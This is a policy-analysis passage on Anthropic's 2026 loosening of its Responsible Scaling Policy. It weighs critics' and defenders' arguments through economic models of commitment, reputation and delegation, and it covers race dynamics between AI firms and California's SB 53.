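For some critics this was the second such disappointment. Ruben Bloom, who has also worked on LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier, and that this was a reason to worry less about their working for a company in the AI race. Later that understanding lapsed and the RSP became the reason, until it was loosened too. Zvi also had the impression in those years that Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He says that people based major life decisions on it, that Anthropic should have known this, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them. By April 2026 he considered Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code to be very clearly the frontier.

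The impression had some basis in Anthropic's conduct. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), published the day after the revision, reports the chief executive's account that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of setting off an arms race. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive". The episode helps to explain why people later expected restraint. If his account is right, it also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company gave up money for the sake of caution.

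Thomas replied that Anthropic does what its published policies say it is doing, and that critics should attack it loudly when it doesn't. He said outsiders have often been wrong to believe that Anthropic had bound itself for ever, and he advised against reading company statements so strongly. His distinction between a published policy and a widespread impression is fair. Even Habryka says that the evidence about the frontier is largely private and hard for outsiders to judge, whereas the promise to pause was in writing. One documented case and one disputed case are weak evidence of a pattern.

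But Thomas's advice concedes a good deal to the critics. If outsiders should rely only on published policy, and the company can rewrite that policy, then they should not rely very heavily on it either, as the critics had already concluded.

### Promises for bad times

Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. He argued that people want a commitment so that they can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had written that the company misjudged what the prospects for policy and coordination would be by now. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but the critics think that is when a promise to pause matters.

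Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI risk, goes further and says that, as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive later has backed out when the time came. His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board, though Yudkowsky adds that Google then broke the agreement. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky is working from memory and expected companies to break their promises. Still, Zvi thinks the people who predicted this outcome have earned some credit as forecasters.

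Thomas answered that there had been no single moment of decision. No version of the policy explained what a "commitment" was or how one would remain in force after an amendment. Staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, and more of them could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. This candid answer makes the reliance problem worse, because for about a year Anthropic's employees could see that the company might drop the promise, while a person considering a job offer had only the published text.

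Karnofsky's reply is more promising. He says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 because the policy was badly designed, and that disappointment about regulation was no longer new when the change appeared. If so, the promise would have needed replacing even in good times, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is much weaker. But Kaplan and Bowman explained the same decision by competition and politics. Karnofsky may be accurately describing his own reasons but not the company's, so of the critics' arguments, this objection still has the weakest answer.

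Zvi allows that Anthropic sometimes accepts a cost, and credits it for its dispute with the Pentagon. He has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will do so later. He also promised to admit publicly he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week pretraining delay that Amodei announced in November is an obvious candidate. However, Zvi didn't say how long a pause would have to be, and Anthropic chose the delay at the time, so it is closer to a stand taken now.

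### Why a price may be due even when the change is right

One commentator noticed that critics of the revision tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while defenders talked about consequences. Habryka replied that the case for holding promise-breakers to account is also about consequences, and is not hard to explain. Economists had expressed that argument mathematically four decades earlier.

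Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, took up Kydland and Prescott's inflation problem and asked whether fear of losing the public's trust could keep a central bank to its word without a law. In their model, with the signs turned round so that higher is better, the bank's payoff each year is

b(π − πᵉ) − (a/2)π²

π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they made their plans. The first term is the benefit of surprise inflation, worth b for each percentage point by which π exceeds πᵉ. Besides lowering unemployment, surprise inflation reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that one extra point in 1981 would have saved the US government about $10 billion. The second term is the harm from inflation itself, which grows faster as inflation rises.

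Suppose first that the bank is free to choose inflation as it likes. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, describe this discretion as a rule that gives no guarantees about future behaviour. The bank takes expectations as fixed and raises inflation, π, until the extra benefit, b, equals the extra harm, aπ, which happens at π = b/a. But people can work this out and expect inflation of b/a, so the bank does the harm without getting the benefit of surprising them.

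With a = 1 and b = 10, the bank can end up in three positions:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the bank breaks it | 0% | 10% | +50 |
| People believe a promise of zero, and the bank keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People believe no promise | 10% | 10% | −50 |

The bank gains 50 by breaking a promise of zero inflation that people believe. Barro and Gordon assume that people then distrust the bank for one year. They expect 10% inflation that year, the bank delivers it, and the year after that they trust the bank again. The bank loses 50 in the year of distrust compared with a year of trust, but the loss comes later, so the bank multiplies it by a discount factor q, which is below 1. If q is 0.9, the loss counts as 45 today. That is less than the gain, so the bank breaks its promise. People foresee this,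 so they never believe a promise of zero inflation.

They can believe a looser one. If the bank promises some inflation rate π* above zero, cheating gains it (a/2)(b/a − π*)², and the year of distrust costs it q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²]. As π* rises from zero, the temptation shrinks faster than the punishment. The two are equal at

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

This is the strictest promise the bank can keep. When q is 0.9, the fraction is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, so a bank that would produce 10% inflation if left alone can credibly promise about 0.5%. If q is 0.5, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 3.3%.

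A promise that was once safe can also become unsafe. Suppose the bank has promised that 0.5%, and then a war or a recession doubles b from 10 to 20. The temptation rises from about 45 to about 190, but the punishment rises only to about 180. The bank now breaks a promise it would have kept the year before, because cheating has become more rewarding. It has learnt nothing new about the harm inflation does, and its character has not changed.

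### A company with rising stakes

The same reasoning can be roughly illustrated for an AI company with invented numbers. Suppose that being believed is worth 2 units a year to the company, through easier hiring and more patient regulators, and that its discount factor is 0.8. If it breaks its promise, it loses this benefit permanently, starting next year. The present value of the loss is 1.6 + 1.28 + 1.02 + … = 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 8 units. The company therefore keeps the promise only as long as it would gain no more than 8 units by breaking it.

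When the company makes the promise, skipping a pause might gain it 3. A few years later, when it has large customers and close rivals, skipping the same pause might gain it 12. For the company to keep its promise, being believed would now have to be worth 3 a year. If being believed is still worth only 2, the company will break the promise, even though nobody has found a flaw in it.

Anthropic's stakes certainly rose. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter article, puts the company's value at around $4 billion when it published the first RSP. In 2025 Fortune gave a figure of $183 billion, with annualised revenue on course to reach more than ten times what the company had generated in 2024. These figures don't measure what Anthropic would gain by skipping a pause. A larger company may also have more to gain from being trusted, but nothing guarantees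 that the two will grow at the same pace. The newsletter's title is close to what the model predicts, though a company that had honestly found a design flaw might have revised its policy at the same moment. (Later work on hidden motives asks what observers can infer in such cases.)

The result also depends on how long people stay angry. The company would lose only 3.9 by breaking the promise if it regained its reputation after three years, and only 1.6 if it did so after one. Barro and Gordon argue more generally that a lost reputation cannot return instantly, because then breaking a promise would bring no punishment and people could not believe any promise.

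One of Karnofsky's main complaints is that people presume a looser commitment is a bad sign instead of judging each revision on its merits. Zvi answers that people's anger was what was supposed to enforce the policy. The model supports Zvi here, but it does not support unlimited anger. In its simplest form, the best punishment for cheating lasts for ever, because nobody actually cheats and so the threat does no harm. But Barro and Gordon also consider a bank whose inflation depends partly on events it can't control, so that people sometimes punish it by mistake. In that case the best punishment probably ends at some point. Outsiders judging an AI company can easily mistake an honest repair for an excuse, so a real but temporary loss of trust seems about right, though the theory doesn't determine how long it should last.

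A reputation is also only worth protecting if it will matter later. Barro and Gordon note that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year the bank has no reputation left to protect, so people expect it to cheat. Because they will distrust it then whatever it does, it has no reason to keep its word the year before either, and so on back to the start. AI companies face no fixed final date, but a company that expects the race to be decided within a few years will care less about being distrusted afterwards. If its discount factor fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the most it would give up to keep its word would fall from 8 to 2.

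### A promise that was too strict to believe

The model also poses a problem for the critics. In its equilibrium, people believe only promises the bank will keep, and it would not keep a promise of zero inflation. A promise to pause AI development for as long as necessary, whatever competitors do, looks like the AI equivalent. A well-informed observer in 2023 could have seen that the temptation to break it would grow, and discounted it from the start. Yudkowsky says he never had the slightest faith in it, and Thomas says he has thought unilateral pauses relatively unlikely for some time. If most people had been as sceptical, Anthropic would have had little credibility to lose in 2026, and a weaker promise it could keep would have been worth more than the one it dropped.

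Barro and Gordon assume that everyone understands the bank's incentives, but many people were less sceptical of Anthropic, whose own staff told applicants that the policy would hold. A company that wins trust this way and later withdraws the promise is closer to the top row of the table, where the bank does best because people believed something they shouldn't have. Anthropic may not have planned this, since Thomas's account suggests that many employees also believed the policy would hold.

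Anthropic can fairly reply that it gave notice. In the model, a central bank that announces a higher inflation target before people make their next plans has not cheated anyone, and Anthropic published version 3.0 before it had declared any model to be over the thresholds that would have forced a long pause. Notice protects people who make their plans afterwards, but it comes too late for those who have already committed themselves. Barro and Gordon describe this problem for someone who buys a government bond based on the inflation they expect that day. Unexpected inflation later reduces the bond's value, however openly the government explains itself. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause is in much the same position.

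## The view that replacing a flawed commitment can raise credibility

Defenders of Anthropic's revision think a company can become more believable by dropping a promise it was never going to keep. Karnofsky (2026) makes the most detailed case for this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes for himself, not Anthropic, but he has a professional stake and also a personal one, since he is married to the company's president.

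In 2023, he wanted such policies to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, give governments tested practices to write into law, and build agreement about the risks. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core aim. A company will work hard to meet a standard it has published, even if it could break the promise, because falling short would be embarrassing.

He thinks the old policy partly worked. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons far better than they would have without it. That took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, including those dealing with customers whose harmless requests were blocked by the filters. He is less sure that the policy worked for security. Staff worked hard to protect model weights, notably by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected duller precautions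 against a wider range of attacks. He concludes that safety targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

### How a costly threshold distorts risk assessment

Anthropic's higher thresholds did not fit that description. If the company found that a model had crossed one, its policy called for a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky thought could cause the company extreme damage without helping the public much. Anthropic also ran the tests and interpreted the results. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He felt it himself, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

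A made-up example shows how this can happen without anybody lying. Suppose a company would lose 10 units by missing a dangerous model, and declaring the model over a threshold prevents that loss. A company that loses 2 units by declaring should do so once it puts the chance of danger above 20%. A company that loses 9 units, because declaring triggers a pause, will wait until the chance is above 90%. If both put the chance at 50% on the same evidence, the first will report a dangerous model and the second a safe one. The loss from a pause is a reason to think hard about pausing, but it isn't evidence about what the model can do.

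The evidence for this distortion at Anthropic is mainly Karnofsky's testimony, though later events are consistent with it. In November 2026, nine months after removing the pause, the company declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. But its models had improved a great deal by then, and it might have made the same finding under the old rules.

The argument is also awkward for Anthropic. If the prospect of a pause put pressure on its assessments in 2025, outsiders have some reason to doubt the reassuring ones it published under the old policy. The conflict of interest also remains without the pause, since an alarming Risk Report could upset customers and regulators.

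Outside reviewers would feel less of this pressure. Karnofsky favours using them but explains why Anthropic promised to do so only once its models reach a very high level of capability. A reviewer would have great authority, and if one treated the company unfairly, Anthropic could not easily respond in public without revealing sensitive details. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the work.

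### Safeguards thought to be out of reach

In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the ASL-4 and ASL-5 thresholds within two years. People generally understood those levels to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

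He says the distant target also weakened the daily work. The push to reach ASL-3 had been urgent and focused. For ASL-4, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

Like Anthropic, Karnofsky cites RAND's view that the highest of its five security levels is not yet possible. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's next standard, the old ASL-4 security standard, corresponded to the fourth level. RAND's view therefore does not show that this standard was impossible to meet. For that claim, the argument relies on Karnofsky's judgement about the time available.

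Anthropic could still have kept its promise by stopping. In an interview that Futurism quotes, Kaplan said the company felt that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Karnofsky agrees, at least under present conditions. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

### The grey zone

Anthropic had hoped that the evidence putting a model over a threshold would also persuade others to act. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

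His example is the risk from chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that this risk was high. Anthropic acknowledges that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

A promise to pause at the first of these points commits a company to stop when it cannot convince others that they should stop too. Karnofsky predicts that people would accuse the company of crying wolf, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race is often the most credible party to offer a draw. Amodei similarly argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards good practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

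Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, expect that a pause would have had more influence, because it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have spurred others to act. Neither side has a real case to cite. The closest is the six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, which counts a little against the fear that any unilateral delay would badly hurt the company. But investors may have been reacting to something else, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend, and six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind.

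The delay also supports part of his case, because Anthropic held back even though no rule required it to. He had written that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but that he could not specify them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

### Commitment against flexibility

Economists began to study this trade-off soon after they identified time inconsistency. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This lowers both expected and actual inflation, but the banker does too little to protect jobs after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices.

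Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that Rogoff in effect assumes an infinite political cost of overriding the banker, while other scholars assume that it is zero. In real institutions the cost is somewhere in between. Robert Flood and Peter Isard had suggested in 1989 that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and use its discretion in extreme ones. In a 1992 article, Lohmann proposed letting the government dismiss or overrule a strict central banker, but only at a cost. The government then leaves the banker alone in ordinary times. In a severe shock, the banker gives way, knowing that the government would accept that cost.

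A small example shows why the amount of harm from overriding a rule matters. Let s be the difference between a company's actual circumstances and the ones it foresaw when it made the rule. Keeping the rule does s² units of harm, so a slightly outdated rule does little harm and a badly outdated one does a lot. Overriding the rule does 9 units of harm, in lost trust and internal upheaval. The company overrides the rule only when s² is greater than 9, that is, when s is greater than 3.

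| Difference from what the company foresaw (s) | Cost of keeping the rule | Cost of overriding it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Keep |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | Keep |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | Override |
| 6 | 36 | 9 | Override |

If s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 6, the average loss is 12 under a rule that the company can never override and 6 with the override.

On these figures alone, a free override would be best. A cost is needed because the company may be tempted to drop the rule while it is still useful. Suppose the company also gains 4 in revenue whenever it drops the rule, whether or not circumstances have changed. If overriding costs only 3, the company will drop the rule even when s is zero and the rule fits perfectly. Anyone who understands this will not rely on the rule. If overriding costs 9, the company drops the rule once s passes about 2.2, which is somewhat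 too early but still leaves the rule in force most of the time it is useful. Raising the cost to 13 would move the cut-off back to 3. But if the gain from dropping the rule later grows from 4 to 15, a cost of 13 will be too low.

An override cost of 100 creates the opposite problem. The company now keeps the rule when s is 6 and accepts a loss of 36, even though everyone might agree that the rule no longer makes sense. It may also refuse to adopt a strict rule at all. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify this as a key reason governments avoid firm promises about their currencies, since stronger commitments cost more to break. Karnofsky makes a similar point about AI, saying he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 had he known how people would react to later changes.

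He and the critics disagree partly about how hard it should be to override a commitment. He rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, because this revision took a year of hard work. He thinks revising should be somewhat difficult, but less so than it was for him. The critics want it to be harder because the temptation to override commitments has grown so fast.

### Who decides that an exception is justified

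An override works well only if it is easy to use for good reasons and hard to use for bad ones. In Lohmann's account, an audience deters overrides because it can punish a broken commitment, and audiences differ in what they can notice. Millions of voters can react to a simple event, such as the dismissal of a central banker, but they can't coordinate on a rule with many exceptions. A small group of specialists can follow the details and excuse a departure that the circumstances justify.

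A similar division appeared in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened with the news that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and Zvi notes that almost all mainstream coverage framed it the same way. Kaplan insisted that Anthropic had made no "U-turn". Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits, which is how specialists judge, but even they cannot see most of a company's internal evidence.

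Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) study this problem of private information in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*. In their model, the central bank knows something about the economy that the public does not. It should be free to use that knowledge, but it is also tempted to claim every year that conditions justify a little extra inflation.

In their simplest example, the bank chooses inflation μ so as to make this loss as small as possible:

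½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²]

U is the normal rate of unemployment and x is the inflation people expect. The first bracket is actual unemployment, which falls when inflation is higher than people expected. θ is the inflation rate that conditions call for if the bank ignores unemployment. θ averages zero, and only the bank can see it.

If the bank has complete discretion and people know it, the bank sets μ = U + θ/2. The ideal policy is μ = θ/2, so discretion responds correctly to changing conditions but makes average inflation too high by U. A rule that fixes inflation at zero removes both the excess and the response. Complete discretion has a lower average loss than the fixed rule only if the standard deviation of θ is more than about 1.4 times U. With normal unemployment at 4%, the standard deviation of what the bank privately knows would have to be more than about 5.7 percentage points,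 which is a large amount.

Athey and colleagues show that in a broad class of such economies, the best arrangement caps inflation and lets the central bank choose any rate below the cap. The cap should be lower when the temptation to inflate is stronger, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

Anthropic's new policy is roughly similar. The company promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against known weapons, whatever its competitors do, and leaves itself much more freedom over what to add. But the theory only partly supports the defenders. The limit on a company's discretion should tighten as its commercial stakes rise, unless its private knowledge has also become more important. Athey and colleagues also assume a central bank that wants only what is best for society. A company with shareholders has other aims, so the case for giving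 it discretion is weaker. There is also no agreed measure of the overall risk from an AI model, whereas everyone can check whether inflation is above a cap.

### Why Anthropic did not use its escape clause

Anthropic could have kept its policy and later invoked its existing override, the competitor clause it had widened in 2024. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he gives two reasons against it.

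One argument for replacing the old policy is that keeping it alongside the new Roadmap would have given staff two incompatible plans. The old policy called for whatever safeguards would make the risk very low, while the Roadmap sets out ambitious work that the company can complete. To avoid confusion, Anthropic would have had to tell everyone emphatically that the Roadmap came first, which would have left the old promise with little meaning.

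Karnofsky's other reason is the message that invoking the clause would have sent to rivals. He expects that, in the grey zone, it would not have caused the public alarm some people imagine, or led anyone to act. Instead, other developers would have learnt that a company can scrap its commitments once they become inconvenient. He also thought the promise might start to bind fairly soon, and that revising it then would look worse than revising it early on principle.

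This second reason is the stronger one. METR's original suggested clause, which Karnofsky quotes, required a company to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe and that the catastrophic risks were immediate. A company that does not know whether the risk is high cannot honestly say that. Karnofsky admits that the wording was based on an overestimate of how much capability tests would reveal.

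But the revision also gave Anthropic a freedom that the clause did not. Anthropic could use the clause only if a rival was at or near a threshold, whereas Zvi points out that the new policy allows Anthropic to cross one first. He thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by April 2026, and a leader might have been unable to use the clause at all. So the revision did more than make it more orderly to do what the old policy already allowed.

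### Whether the problem was foreseeable

The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Zvi quotes, says it was "extremely foreseeable" that Anthropic could not keep its promises. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says the incentives were obvious from the first day. Habryka adds that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so.

The written record supports them on competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that launched the idea, METR already expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks, and considered what would happen if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. Karnofsky raised that danger again in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Competition was therefore not new information in 2026, and Kaplan's remark about rivals "blazing ahead" is a poor explanation of what the company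 had learnt.

Karnofsky replies that regulation was supposed to deal with the competition, and that in autumn 2023 it seemed to be on its way. Leading scientists had recently begun to warn the public about catastrophic risk, Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and an American executive order was coming. Anyone who projected that progress forward would have expected a very different 2026. He also says he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, as other large projects of his had.

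This is a fair answer for political conditions, and the width of the grey zone also seems to have been a real discovery. But it does not cover security. Karnofsky recalls thinking even at the start that model weights could not be protected from state attackers if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported including that protection anyway, because he wanted agreement that it was desirable and assumed that people would work something out later. He did not expect readers to take the policy as a hard promise. Still, one of the idea's originators had seen from the beginning a flaw that the revision later corrected.

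### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision and became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options that Anthropic had once it could not meet its own standards:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, falling behind its competitors and, in its own view, losing its ability to do useful safety research.
- It could keep the promise and then invoke the escape clause. That would reward it for arguing that its models added little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot.
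- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

Supporters of this view prefer dropping the promise, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. However, dropping the promise does not remove the incentive that worries them about the escape clause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still lets the company use the same argument. Requiring approval from the board and the Trust is a safeguard, but Anthropic's own staff still write the Risk Report.

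They also describe how the policy's starting point has changed. The old policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company probably has to explain itself more when it lowers a standard than when it fails to raise one.

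They still have several worries. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a Risk Report will attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. This troubles them less than others because they already doubted that the company would pause. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR welcomes the new reports but has a similar concern. He fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

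Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will treat the revision as permission to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation, which it has since done. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), while still warning that unilateral slowdowns could backfire. Amodei followed with proposals for a federal law in November.

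They would have liked more promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. Such promises place a relatively small burden on the company and are easy for outsiders to check.

Williams and Freund think that whether Anthropic regains trust depends on whether it carries out the new policy, and one early result is encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed its goal of finding more weaknesses in its own safeguards than its bug bounty participants could. It had been only moderately confident of success, so the target was not trivial. But Williams and Freund had also warned that Anthropic would be assessing its own work, and here it set the goal, built the system, ran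 the comparison and announced that it had passed.

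## The view that only outside enforcement makes commitments credible

A third group thinks the promise both sides are arguing over was never worth much. Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and could change the text with its own board's approval. On this view, people who have trusted the company less since February 2026 trusted it too much in 2023. Zvi reports that some observers now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

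*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) applies this reasoning to the plan for slowing AI development that Amodei published in September. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise any of them once it becomes inconvenient. He also points out that Amodei's worries had not delayed the stock market listing. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and Karpf expects voluntary arrangements such as embedded evaluators to fail without such enforcement. He would rather see existing regulators use their powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

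Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, want more than better-enforced promises. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs under an international agreement that governments would uphold by force if necessary. The institute's open letter of the same year asked laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't do so quickly, but the laboratories continued training. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

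Karnofsky, who defends Anthropic's revision, also doesn't think companies can deal with competition alone, and always expected regulation to do that. He differs from this group mainly in thinking that voluntary promises were useful in the meantime.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much such a statement can convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

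Suppose 30% of AI companies are careful and would keep a promise to pause, and the rest are careless and would not. Being believed is worth 5 units to either kind, so both promise. A listener who hears the promise should think there is a 30% chance that the company is careful. Now suppose an outside body imposes a fine of 8 units on any company that breaks the promise. A careless company would lose 3 units by promising, so it doesn't promise, and the listener can believe any company that does. Careful companies benefit from the fine because without it listeners couldn't tell them from careless ones.

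Breaking its promise damaged Anthropic's reputation, so the company had some reason to keep it even without outside enforcement. Sceptics who think only outside enforcement makes commitments credible have the strongest case when such damage is small compared with what a company gains by breaking its word.

### Delegation and Walsh's contract

One remedy is to let somebody else make the decision. Rogoff's proposal to appoint a strict central banker was an early version, and governments later gave many central banks legal independence, as Britain did from 1997. For AI, a regulator with no stake in the company's revenue could decide when training must stop. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes nearest to that role when the company justifies a risk by pointing to its competitors, because the Trust must then approve the Risk Report.

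A delegate who is strict by temperament may be too rigid in a crisis. In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh proposed a contract that would leave the central banker free to respond to events but impose a penalty in proportion to inflation. His idea is easy to see with a slightly altered version of Barro and Gordon's payoff:

b(π − πᵉ) − (a/2)(π − θ)² − pπ

As before, π is actual inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation and b is the benefit of each point of surprise inflation. θ is the inflation rate that conditions call for, and p is the penalty for each point of inflation. The banker does best by setting

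π = θ + (b − p)/a

With a = 1, b = 10 and no penalty, inflation is always 10 points too high. A penalty of 10 per point removes the excess and still lets the banker respond fully to changes in θ, which a fixed rule would prevent.

The penalty has to match b, the temptation to inflate. If b doubles to 20 and the penalty stays at 10, inflation is again 10 points too high. Walsh's contract also relies on a published measure of inflation that the banker cannot dispute, and there is no such measure for AI risk.

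### When two companies can restrain each other

Regulators may be unnecessary if competitors can restrain each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms can do this.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger if neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, disaster could strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

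The firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they "pace", they both advance at speed g and never face any danger. If they race, their profits grow faster but may end at any time. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the two paths are worth the following multiples of current annual profit:

- pacing together: 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- racing together: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

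Pacing together is worth more than breaking away to race when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, either firm would do better to race, so they cannot pace forever.

If a firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress will reduce the firm's profit either way, so by slowing down the firm gives up the full benefit α of its own progress. Slowing down then makes sense only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α, which is a higher threshold.

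With the invented values α = 0.4, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, the two cut-offs are hazard rates of 5% and 20% a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 10% a year | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 25% a year | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed. Kaplan was describing this situation when he said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". He is right if the rival will never respond and the hazard is below the upper cut-off. But the firms can also hold each other to the slower pace if each threatens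 to race forever once the other starts racing. This works without a regulator as long as both firms expect each other to pace, though a government might help to create that expectation.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. With the figures above and a hazard of 10%, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 3.3 years. At 6%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators.

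If the firms start with capabilities far above the threshold, they race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the danger would continue meanwhile.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator, so the claim that only outside enforcement works is too strong. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They race at a hazard of 3% a year, even though that adds up to a 26% chance of disaster over ten years. People who own no shares but would suffer in the disaster would probably choose differently, and the firms have no reason to consult them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took other people's losses into account. A liability law could make them do so.

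### Legal duties to publish and follow a framework

California has gone furthest in making company frameworks legally binding. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

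SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break a framework still in force, but lets the company weaken the framework if it gives a reason. Anthropic could have dropped a commitment to pause from a framework covered by SB 53, just as it dropped the one in its RSP. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and said the RSP would remain voluntary, so the duty to comply with the California framework does not automatically extend to promises in the RSP.

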